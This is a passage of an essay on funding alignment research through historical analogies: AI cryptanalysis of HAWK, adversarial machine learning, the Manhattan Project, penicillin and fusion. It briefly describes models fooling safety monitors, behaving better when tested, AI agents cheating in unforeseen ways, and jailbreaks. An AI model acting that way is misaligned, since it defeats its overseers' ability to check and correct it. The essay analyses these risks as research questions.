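It is harder to say how much time the AI saved, because someone might have broken HAWK before long without Mythos. HAWK had been through two years of expert review, and Mythos needed less than three days to find its attack. But Cryptography Engineering points out that the attack combines known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics, and other researchers were getting close. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July describes a weaker attack, and its author later said that GPT-5.6 had produced it. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026) claims an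 attack that would be much faster than Anthropic's if four unproven mathematical assumptions hold.

Anthropic also doesn't count the targets on which Mythos found nothing. *CryptanalysisBench* partly fills this gap, although several of its authors work at Anthropic. In it, Fluri and colleagues gave five AI models 191 designs to attack. The models succeeded between 65 and 86 percent of the time on the 49 designs with known practical attacks, though they may sometimes have remembered a published attack. Each model also broke between six and 12 of the other 142 designs at full strength.

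People still have to check what the models produce. Mythos also improved an attack on seven-round AES, though the attack takes too much computation for anyone to run. The model found the improvement in a week, but Anthropic says two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because people can run it and see whether it recovers a key.

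The foundation's 20 million dollars would pay for 200 searches like the one on HAWK at 100,000 dollars each, not counting the cost of checking them. In alignment, such searches would be most useful for claims that a computer can test, as with automated alignment research.

### How closely cryptography resembles alignment

Cryptographers have an exact definition of failure, which alignment researchers mostly lack. People can disagree about whether a model deceived its user, but not about whether a program recovered a secret key. Unlike an AI model, a cipher also can't detect a test and behave better during it, and its design stays the same while people study it.

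Independent attackers also have strong reasons to publish, because they gain a reputation and some have rival designs in the same competition. NIST also encourages them. In December 2025, when HAWK was still in the second round, Liu (2025) invited people on NIST's behalf to attack the candidates and find errors in their proofs, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. Breaking a candidate does no harm because nobody depends on it yet. AI companies, by contrast, keep their most capable models private and release new ones before outsiders have had years to study them.

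The comparison fits best where alignment researchers can set up a similar game. In control research, for example, one team could publish a monitoring system and others could try to get a harmful action past it within a fixed number of attempts, so everyone would know who had won. The organisers could start with many monitoring systems, drop those that fail, and have the attackers concentrate on the rest. They should also keep at least two systems that rely on different assumptions, even if one performs worse.

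Cryptographers in the competition were also preparing for a kind of quantum computer that nobody had built, and their record on this is less reassuring. Bernstein points out that none of the breaks came from quantum attacks, although quantum computers were the reason for the competition. Such attacks may rarely matter, or they may be too hard to find.

NIST's rules may have discouraged people from looking for quantum attacks. An attack counted if it needed fewer than 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or fewer than about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones, and for almost all the designs the best known attacks were closer to the first threshold. Cryptanalysts therefore had more reason to improve ordinary attacks. In an alignment competition, researchers might likewise concentrate on attacks that today's models can carry out, because those would be the easiest way to win. A defence could survive years of such attacks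 and still be untested against the more capable systems it was meant for.

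## Computer security and adversarial machine learning

Cryptography is an unusually well-defined part of computer security because researchers agree on what it means to break a cipher. Most security work protects whole systems of programs, machines and people, which can fail in ways nobody foresaw. Some researchers think alignment is a problem of this kind. Others draw a warning from adversarial machine learning, where researchers spent ten years on a problem that looked simple and still haven't solved it.

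### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, argues that alignment researchers need a "security mindset". People with this mindset ask how a design could fail before they ask how it works. He explains the idea in MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*.

In one of its examples, a program accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, someone who tried a billion random inputs every second would almost certainly not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might. Yudkowsky adds that the attacker matters less than the search, because any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never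 imagined.

Most programmers who worry about security imagine attacks and block them one by one, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. To protect a file of passwords, they might encrypt it, hide the key somewhere else, and then encrypt the key too. But an attacker who finds a way to read one hidden file can probably read the others. A better design stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse, so the designer no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

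Memory-safe programming languages similarly make security less dependent on the assumption that programmers never make mistakes. In C, an older language, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't, and attackers have exploited such mistakes for decades. Rust and Java prevent most of them automatically.

Yudkowsky wants AI developers to build systems whose safety doesn't depend on the developers' guesses. For example, he would rather a developer make a system stop and wait for a person's approval after a set amount of improvement than assume it won't become much more capable overnight, while nobody is watching.

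He is also wary of combining many weak defences. Someone who knows little cryptography might apply twenty home-made codes in a row, thinking that they can't all be breakable, and an intern at an intelligence agency would break them all in an afternoon. Dung and Mai's arithmetic on shared assumptions supports his concern, but he goes further and recommends one strong main defence, with the others as fallbacks. Funders would find this advice hard to follow, because alignment researchers have no accepted equivalent of the password hash.

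### Nine thousand papers on one problem

Carlini gave alignment researchers a more concrete warning in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. About ten years earlier, researchers had discovered that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice could make a model mislabel it. In his example, a model identifies a cat with 88 percent confidence, then labels an almost identical picture as guacamole with 99 percent confidence. He admits that this mistake threatens nobody, but it showed how badly a model that does well on ordinary photographs can behave in the worst case.

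Carlini counted more than 9,000 papers on the subject. His public list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Many of those papers study attacks or measurement and don't propose a defence.

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of photographs that it still labels correctly after the attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks on every defence, including old ones, so its scores are comparable over time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the later records.

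| Date | Robust accuracy of the leading defence |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% |
| 2019 | 60% |
| Late 2020 | 66% |
| 2023 | 71% |
| 2024 | 74% |

(A model with no defence labels 95 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, and none under attack.)

These are real gains, and few parts of security can measure their progress so exactly. But Carlini had hoped for more. Extrapolating from the scores up to 2020 gave roughly 90 percent by the time of his talk, about four years later. He says progress reached a plateau, which is slightly too harsh, since the best score rose by 8 points between late 2020 and 2024, after rising by 22 points between 2018 and late 2020. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models from the main leaderboard, and none was newer than 2024, so either the best score has barely risen since then or people have lost interest in improving it.

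Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether bigger models and more data would be enough to achieve robustness to adversarial attacks. They trained models of many sizes, fitted formulas to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent. Matching human performance would take about 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 top-end chips.

They also showed some of the altered photographs to people, who scored around 90 percent too. In about one case in ten, the attack had changed the photograph so much that its original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it suggests that a perfect score was never possible. Researchers had chosen this problem because it was clearly defined, but the target they worked towards for years was partly wrong.

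### Why so many defences added so little

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. In a talk, Carlini described one defence from a leading security conference. The defended model labelled 92 percent of ordinary photographs correctly, and its designers reported that it did even better under attack. After Carlini made a small correction to their test, its accuracy under attack fell to 5 percent.

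RobustBench's leaderboard from late 2020 lists 45 defences. Sixteen of them scored lower than the 2018 baseline, though some of those used smaller networks. Two that had appeared at major conferences scored under 0.3 percent. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, notes that almost every defence scored lower against the standard set of attacks than in its designers' published results.

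Many of the failed defences had the same flaw. They stopped the usual tests from finding a model's errors but did not remove the errors. Their designs looked different on paper, so researchers who counted them would have thought the field was diverse.

Weak testing also made it hard to benefit from the defences that worked. If researchers propose 1,000 defences and 50 of them work, a weak test might pass all 50 along with 80 percent of the faulty ones. Of the 810 that pass, only about 6 percent work. A strict test that passes all 50 but just 2 percent of the faulty ones leaves 69, of which about 72 percent work. If researchers proposed 10,000 defences at the same success rate, the weak test would still give a funder a list in which about 94 percent of the defences were faulty.

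Most of the progress came from a single method, adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model during training and correct its mistakes. Later teams improved the results with larger models and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial images. So after strict tests had ruled out most other methods, concentrating on adversarial training worked well for several years. Now that larger scale helps less, Bartoldson and colleagues think the field needs more efficient training methods and new model designs, which is an argument for spreading effort across several approaches again.

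The field's organisation may not be the main reason for its poor record. Carlini suggests that the problem may have been too hard, in which case no division of the funding would have solved it. Researchers also had little outside pressure to succeed, because nobody was losing money when an altered picture of a cat was classified as guacamole.

### Language models have made it harder

Some of the same researchers now think the situation is worse. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, that the field has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Carlini is one of the four authors, so the paper isn't independent support for his talk.

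| | Image models | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a successful attack | The model gives the wrong label | The model produces something harmful, which has no formal definition |
| What the attacker can do | Make small changes to a photograph | Write almost anything, and sometimes alter the model |
| How researchers find the worst case | Automatic search works well | Human experts do better than automatic search |
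| How researchers score a defence | Accuracy on a fixed set of photographs | Often by asking another model to judge the answers |

The goal of machine unlearning has become less precise. Researchers originally wanted to remove one training example from a model, so that nobody could distinguish the result from a model trained without it. That goal is exact, and exact solutions exist. With language models, developers want to remove all knowledge of biological weapons while keeping knowledge of biology, and nobody can define the boundary between the two precisely.

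Using another model to score a defence introduces errors. If the defence is a filter that works much like the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score and still miss whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses every request also looks very safe. And companies update their models without announcing it, so two teams may be testing different systems.

Rando and colleagues respond to several more hopeful arguments, including that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but reply that most models still produce harmful answers under a determined attack, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable. AI agents have also improved models' scores on jailbreak benchmarks, but a higher score is little evidence of how a model behaves in the worst case.

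Another hope is that several imperfect safeguards together will be enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have protected users, but worry that the systems are becoming too complicated and secret for outsiders to test. Part of their paper may soon be out of date, because AI agents can now find new attacks on ciphers and may soon be better than human experts at searching for weaknesses in language models.

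Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that includes the problem of adversarial examples, which thousands of papers haven't solved. If a safety plan works only when a model refuses a dangerous request however anyone phrases it, the plan requires solving that problem and more. A plan that limits what the model can do after a bad answer may avoid the problem. Control research avoids only part of it, because a model working against its developers might look for inputs that fool the system monitoring it.

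Rando and colleagues recommend that scientists study small, exact problems, including the old one. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives academic researchers similar advice. This doesn't conflict with Carlini's warning, because scientists can keep learning from a problem they haven't solved, but a company shouldn't release a system whose safety depends on solving it.

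When someone asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, Carlini said it might, because there are far fewer possible inputs. But he can check a defence for an image model in two days, and he doesn't think anyone knows how to do this for a language model.

### Whether training is an opponent

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that security is the wrong comparison for much of alignment because the process of training a model isn't an adversary. When a security product blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers study it and soon get past it nearly every time. The mathematics of training won't change in response to a method that produces a well-behaved model 99 percent of the time.

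He adds that most human activities aren't like security, and that nobody would raise children with a security mindset. Machine learning is also unusual in that engineers can swap two neighbouring layers of a large model with little effect, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic procedure usually breaks it.

Pope accepts that users attack models after release, and that a misaligned system would itself be an opponent. A commenter on his essay replied that this is why developers need the security mindset earlier, when they choose what to train a model to do. The commenter thinks most choices would produce a misaligned system, and that it would then be too late to start being careful. Pope thinks good choices are much easier to find. They mainly disagree about how rare good choices are, and comparisons with security can't settle that.

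Pope's argument also doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who had already attributed the danger to search, not hostility. Training is a search for whatever scores well, and the AI agents in the automated research experiment didn't need to be hostile to cheat in unforeseen ways.

Pope suggests that developers could deal with the remaining 1 percent by training several models and having them check one another, though models trained the same way may share their faults.

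Pope's objection about expertise is stronger. People can recognise security experts by what they break, because a break is usually obvious, but it is often unclear whether someone has broken an alignment proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that valued human happiness, which they would learn to recognise from faces and voices. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he points out that the objection rests on beliefs about how AI systems learn that nobody had tested. A cryptographer could have tested a similar objection by running the attack.

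In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the related complaint that the book Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published that year relies on parables and analogies where it should give evidence. The three aren't neutral, since their own work is a target of warnings like the book's.

The comparison with security therefore fits jailbreaks, monitoring and other work where someone is searching for a weakness. It fits the choice of training goals less clearly. The foundation with 20 million dollars could ask each applicant whether their method has to withstand someone searching for weaknesses. If it does, the foundation should find out whether anyone can test the method properly and, if nobody can, fund a better test first.

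## The Manhattan Project and other wartime research

Researchers who worked on altered photographs had no deadline and little outside pressure to succeed. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, feared that Germany would build one first. The project took about three years and about two billion dollars. It concentrated that money on a single goal but pursued several routes to it at once, and an important one failed a year before the end. Even so, people often cite the project as proof that a government can solve a hard problem by spending enough on it.

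### Four horses

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material whose atoms split easily, and in 1942 physicists had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium had to be made in a reactor, and nobody had yet built one.

The three serious proposals for separating uranium were forcing it as a gas through barriers with tiny holes (gaseous diffusion), bending beams of it with magnets, and spinning it in centrifuges. Plutonium was a fourth option, and officials called the competition among the four a horse race. According to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*, a review in May 1942 found that none was clearly ahead.

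James Conant, the chemist who advised the government on the bomb, could choose one method and perhaps end up with nothing, or spend hundreds of millions of dollars pursuing all four. The historian James Hershberg writes in *Conant & the Bomb* that Conant chose all four out of despair at the lack of agreement. Conant's main reason was that Germany might be ahead, in which case even a three-month delay could be fatal. He also admitted that scientists whose methods he rejected might complain in public. A funder may therefore back every method in case some fail, or only to avoid an argument.

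That autumn the project dropped the centrifuge, though its supporters kept trying to revive it. The project later added a fourth separation method, thermal diffusion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* shows how the money had been spent by the end of 1945.

| Route or site | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% |
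| Thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% |
| Plutonium plant at Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos, which designed the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Everything else | 420 | 22% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | |

Every method the project built at full scale worked in the end, so betting on just one of them would probably have produced a bomb eventually. The main benefit of backing several was speed. Although it wasn't the original plan, the three uranium plants worked in series in 1945, each enriching the material further.

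### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that Robert Oppenheimer directed, at first planned to use the same simple design for both uranium and plutonium. A gun would fire one piece of the material into another, and together they would be large enough to explode. The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of the material squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode.

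According to the Department of Energy, the head of weapons engineering gave implosion a low priority because the gun design seemed so practical. Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion in relative obscurity and couldn't make the compression even. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster implosion would be more symmetrical and need less material. Oppenheimer then put George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, in charge of perfecting the technique.

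In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope that releases stray neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would start the reaction early, and the two pieces of plutonium would melt before they came together. On 17 July the laboratory stopped work on the plutonium gun. Unless implosion worked, the plutonium from Hanford would be useless in the war.

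Leslie Groves, the general in charge, didn't want to lose the time and money already spent on plutonium. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* reports that scientists moved to implosion within days. Oppenheimer created two new divisions, one to design the implosion bomb and one for its explosives, while a smaller group finished the uranium gun. More scientists, machinists and soldiers arrived that autumn. In September the laboratory suspended work on liquid deuterium for a possible hydrogen bomb. By April 1945 it had frozen the implosion design. It exploded the first implosion bomb in the desert on 16 July, a day short of a year after abandoning the plutonium gun.

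A funder who had backed only the leading design would have lost the use of a $390 million plant, and continuing work on implosion, the less popular design, had cost very little. But the first bomb used in the war didn't need implosion. In August 1944 Groves had promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August. He expected only one or two more of that type by the end of the year, so implosion mainly provided more bombs sooner, including the one dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August.

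### When it pays to start several paths

After the war the US Air Force sometimes paid for several competing designs of the same weapon. Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he concluded that pursuing several approaches in parallel is most worthwhile when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He published a fuller version of the argument in 1961.

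His reasoning depends on the funder learning about costs partway through a project. Suppose that each independent path to completing the project will cost either 200 million or 400 million dollars, with equal probability, and that the funder finds out which after a first stage costing 10 million. The funder can start several paths, compare them after the first stage and complete only the cheapest.

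| Paths started | Cost of first stages | Expected cost to complete the best | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 310 |
| 2 | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| 3 | 30 | 225 | 255 |
| 4 | 40 | 212.5 | 252.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 206 | 256 |

(In millions of dollars.)

Starting four paths has the lowest expected cost here, although the funder will abandon three of them. If the first stage cost 60 million instead, adding a second path would raise the expected total from 360 to 370 million. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) similarly found that when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, the best number of trials falls as each trial becomes more expensive.

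The two bomb designs fit Nelson's argument well. Design work was cheap compared with the plants, and one measurement showed which design wouldn't work with plutonium. The plants fit less well, because the project built three enormous ones before anyone knew which was best. That was wasteful if the aim was to save money, but waiting to learn more would have delayed the project.

Companies left to themselves don't necessarily try the right number of parallel approaches to a research problem. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* uses a simple model to argue that some duplication raises the chance of success, but that competing firms may duplicate too much. In alignment, rival companies might duplicate one another's work on commercially useful agendas.

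### The chance of finishing by a deadline

Suppose that a path takes *T* years on average, and that its chance of finishing in the next month is always the same, however long people have worked on it. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. The probability that the path is still unfinished at a deadline *D* years away is exp(−*D*/*T*). If *n* paths are independent, the probability that all of them are unfinished is exp(−*nD*/*T*), so the chance that at least one finishes in time is

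1 − exp(−*nD*/*T*)

With an average of ten years for each path:

| Paths | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 63% |
| 2 | 45% | 86% |
| 4 | 70% | 98% |
| 8 | 91% | 99.97% |

Going from one path to four adds 44 percentage points when the deadline is three years away and 35 when it is ten years away.

But the formula assumes that each path has its own staff. If one team divides its time equally among four paths and each moves at a quarter of the speed, the average time per path rises to 40 years, and the chance of success within three years drops back to 26 percent. Forty alignment groups competing for the same few experienced researchers would have part of this problem, even with separate budgets.

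As with drug projects, a shared assumption lowers the odds of success. If all four paths depend on an assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, their chance of success in three years falls from 70 to 56 percent.

Some work also has a minimum duration. Suppose each path needs at least two years, for instance to build a plant, and then eight more on average. The mean is still ten years, but the chance that at least one of four paths finishes within three years is now only 39 percent, and adding more paths cannot bring the time below two years.

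### Penicillin and the wartime contracts

By the summer of 1941, researchers at Oxford had shown that penicillin could cure deadly infections, but they could barely make enough to treat anyone. MIT Technology Review's *Medicine's Manhattan Project* (1999) describes them growing the mould in bedpans and recovering the drug from patients' urine. The mould grew only as a thin film on the surface of a liquid, so making a lot of penicillin would have required an enormous surface area.

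The US government paid for two approaches to making penicillin, according to HistoryNet. One was to find a better way to grow the mould, and the other was to work out the structure of the penicillin molecule and make it from simpler chemicals.

Growing the mould produced penicillin in quantity before chemists could synthesise it. Researchers at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, learned to grow the mould throughout large tanks and fed it a cheap by-product of maize processing. According to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*, manufacturers made 2.3 million doses of penicillin in preparation for the D-Day landings of June 1944. According to Time's *Man-Made Penicillin*, a team led by Vincent du Vigneaud announced the first synthetic version after the war, building on work that British and American chemists had done during it.

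Pursuing both routes clearly helped, because funding only synthesis would have left no penicillin for the invasion. It also helped that the routes could be compared by how much working penicillin they produced. Alignment researchers can seldom compare two agendas on a single measure like this.

Much of the American money for synthesis came through the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies for many kinds of wartime research. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all the inventions the office funded to study what happened to the places where the work was done. These places developed clusters of technology companies and had more high-tech jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

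This is good evidence that a large burst of spending can influence research for decades. It doesn't show whether the money was well divided, or whether concentrating it brought results sooner. The finding is also a reason for caution in alignment, since a crash programme built around the wrong agendas could train a generation of researchers in them.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In 1946, a year after the atomic bomb was first used, the United States began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft that would be able to stay in the air far longer than any other. The programme had money, experienced contractors and an important military purpose. It also had two possible engine designs. In one, the reactor directly heated air passing through it, while in the other, liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to the engine.

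Congress's auditor, the GAO, reported in 1963 that the nuclear-powered aircraft programme had cost about $1.04 billion over 15 years. Engineers had run jet engines on nuclear heat on the ground, but no aircraft had flown on nuclear power, and nobody had built a prototype. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961. By then, as *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft* explains, accurate long-range missiles had made the aircraft less useful.

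The GAO mostly blamed management. The programme switched between research and a rush to build a weapon, and the Department of Defense once took more than two years to make an important decision. Facilities that cost $17 million were hardly used. But auditors look for administrative faults, and the GAO didn't examine whether the changes of direction had been justified. The aircraft might have failed even under good management, because a reactor needs heavy shielding to protect the crew.

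The Atomic Energy Commission argued that the work had helped later research on reactors for space. That may be true, but a funder who wanted an aircraft by a certain date didn't get one.

This record helps correct for survivorship bias. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) found people calling for a new Manhattan Project for cancer, fusion power and even nutritional supplements. Nobody cites the failed nuclear-powered aircraft program as a model, and people don't usually mention the peacetime missions that missed their deadlines.

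### How closely the bomb resembles alignment

The bomb project most resembles alignment research in having a deadline, but its own record with deadlines is mixed. In May 1942 its leaders informally predicted six bombs by July 1944, and the first test came a year after that date. Germany, the country they feared, had surrendered two months before the test and had never seriously tried to build a bomb, so the race that justified the spending was partly imaginary. If forecasts of advanced AI are as unreliable, a funder might spend a lot to meet a date that turns out to be too early or too late.

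In most other ways the match is poor. Physicists already knew the basic principles when the large spending began. They weren't completely certain, because in April 1943 they still hadn't measured how many neutrons an atom releases when a fast neutron splits it. But *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the project's official history, calls it extremely unlikely that an efficient explosion would prove physically impossible. Alignment researchers have no comparable confidence that their problem has a solution of a known kind.

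The project's scientists also got clear answers from their experiments. The test of July 1945 showed within seconds that implosion worked, and earlier measurements of plutonium had ruled out a gun design for plutonium almost as decisively. No alignment experiment has led the field to abandon its preferred method within a week. The project also needed only a single explosion to succeed, while a safe AI system has to keep behaving well.

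The difference in what the researchers knew affects what money can buy. According to Wellerstein, about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went to the sites that produced uranium and plutonium, and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, most of them building and running plants whose purpose they didn't know. The project could use so much money because the biggest remaining obstacles were industrial. In alignment, computing power and AI agents may play a similar role for work that a computer can score, but nobody knows what to build to produce an understanding of very capable systems.

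Secrecy also made mistakes harder to catch. Hershberg writes that Conant was the only scientist in a position to judge the whole project, because everyone else saw only a part of it. Conant ordered a review of the plutonium work after receiving conflicting estimates of how pure the metal had to be. A less sceptical person in his place might have let the project continue much longer with a wrong assumption. Companies that keep their alignment work private run the same risk.

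### Calls for another one

Proposals for a "Manhattan Project" in AI have had different aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed one to make AI safe. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one to build AI at least as capable as humans. According to Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

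Much of the 2025 debate was about a project to build advanced AI, and it often focused on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that leading AI companies are highly vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and that China has almost certainly penetrated all of them. Outsiders can't easily check that claim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their models from well-resourced thieves without government help.

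The wartime record only weakly supports this argument. Wellerstein notes that the bomb project kept its secrets from Congress and the American public, but not from the Soviet Union, whose spies penetrated it deeply.

Other critics think a national project would be dangerous even if it kept its secrets. The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls the race to build such systems a "suicide race". Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, reports that Schmidt and two co-authors warned that treating AI like the race for the bomb could backfire.

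Some writers suggest different models. Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme because it involved more of society. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage promotes an international "CERN for AI" but concedes that nobody has worked out a plan detailed enough to win real support.

A project devoted only to safety would avoid some of these objections if it kept that purpose. The bomb project's purpose changed. Its scientists began out of fear of a German bomb, but Wellerstein describes how, as the work progressed, its leaders came to assume that they would use the weapon whether or not the enemy had one. A safety project that employed the best AI researchers and owned vast amounts of computing power could similarly turn into a project to build more capable systems.

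The large spending began only after small groups had spent about three years on measurements and calculations, and encouraging British calculations persuaded the Americans to expand. Alignment researchers have nothing like those calculations yet, so twenty billion dollars now might mostly pay for larger versions of today's research agendas.

The foundation with 20 million dollars could copy the cheaper part of the model. It could give twenty groups 300,000 dollars each for a year, ask each to name in advance a result that would make it stop, and then divide the remaining 14 million among the best four. This would help only if the first year's results were evidence of which agendas would work on much more capable systems. For agendas where they weren't, the foundation would still have to guess whether to continue funding them after spending six million dollars on the first year.

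## Fusion energy and the War on Cancer

The physicists who built the atomic bomb knew most of the basic science before the large spending began. Two American missions of the 1970s, to generate power from nuclear fusion and to cure cancer, began with much less of their basic science settled. Both ran decades past the dates their supporters hoped for. But cancer death rates eventually fell a long way, and fusion may still produce electricity, so a funder also has to consider how much a late success is worth.

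### Four dates for one power plant

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two heavy forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium. They join readily only at around 100 million degrees, when the fuel is a plasma (a gas of charged particles). The leading design, the tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber.

In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration laid out a route to a demonstration fusion power plant in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*. The plan described five levels of effort and gave a target date for each except the lowest, at which a practical fusion plant might never be built.

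| Level of effort | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady research | Possibly never | – |
| Moderately expanding | About 2005 | 16.2 |
| Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Accelerated | About 1993 | 14.8 |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

On these figures, a slower programme saves no money because it has to run its laboratories for more years. Only the last step, to 1990, costs much more.

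Some people doubted the dates. GAO (1979) told Congress that nobody knew when fusion would become commercially viable, and that it wouldn't solve the country's near- or mid-term energy problems.

### What Congress paid

Fusion budgets were rising fast when ERDA wrote its plan. *Starpower*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows them growing from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976. In 1980 Congress passed a law calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the law, according to *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004). In 1985 the Department of Energy wrote that there was less urgency (Department of Energy, 1985).

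The aggressive plan called for 1,041 million dollars in 1995. The actual budget that year was 365 million, or about 160 to 180 million in 1978 dollars, roughly a sixth of the planned amount. Congress then gave the programme 40 percent less than the department requested for 1996, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* records, and told it to concentrate on science.

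Dean chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, so he has a reason to blame the budget. But the funding gap is so large that his stake in the plan hardly matters. ERDA's 1998 date depended on money the program never received.

### Betting on the tokamak

ERDA favoured the tokamak but didn't plan to rely on it alone. In the aggressive version of its plan, tokamaks would get 48 percent of the construction money, rival ways of confining the plasma 36 percent, and shared engineering facilities the rest. Officials would assess the tokamak in 1979, magnetic mirrors (which trap plasma between two strong magnetic fields) in 1982 and other designs in 1985. If the tokamak did poorly, the demonstration plant in 2004 could be a mirror instead. This is close to Nelson's advice to start several approaches and choose among them later.

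When budgets shrank, managers protected the tokamak by cutting the other designs. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory finished a large mirror machine in 1986 for about 370 million dollars, and the government shut it down before it ran any experiments. That year ERAB (1986), the department's advisory board, warned that focusing too early on the conventional tokamak might delay an attractive commercial reactor if another design turned out to be better. Dean describes a "revolt, of sorts" by scientists in the early 1990s, which slowed the tokamak programme and modestly revived work on other designs.

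The tokamak did have the best results. A review panel found in 1995 that the fusion power produced in experiments had risen 100-million-fold in 20 years, according to AIP's summary of its report. In 1997 the Joint European Torus, a tokamak in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from about 24 megawatts of heating. A funder choosing one design in the 1980s would have had good reasons to choose the tokamak.

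### ITER

The next step was ITER, a much larger tokamak in southern France. Europe, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are paying for it. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion heat from 50 megawatts of heating, but it won't generate electricity. The project replaced a schedule that had been unrealistic for several years (ITER, 2024).

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
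|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium fuel | 2035 | 2039 |

The nine-year delay above is partly misleading. The 2025 milestone was a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, and the new schedule starts with a more complete machine. The deuterium and tritium experiments, which matter most, are four years later than in the 2016 schedule, which was already late. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026), a Turkish newspaper article, puts the total delay since the original timetable at about 18 years.

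ITER blames the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, poor quality control and optimistic planning. Engineers found cracks in cooling pipes and had to replace about 23 kilometres of them. ITER's *Press conference* estimates the extra cost of the new schedule at 5 billion euros, and Gizmodo cites a total above 22 billion dollars, four times the first estimates.

ITER's assembly has recently gone better. Workers had installed six of the nine main modules by July 2026, almost half a year ahead of the current schedule, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

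### Money, concentration or difficulty

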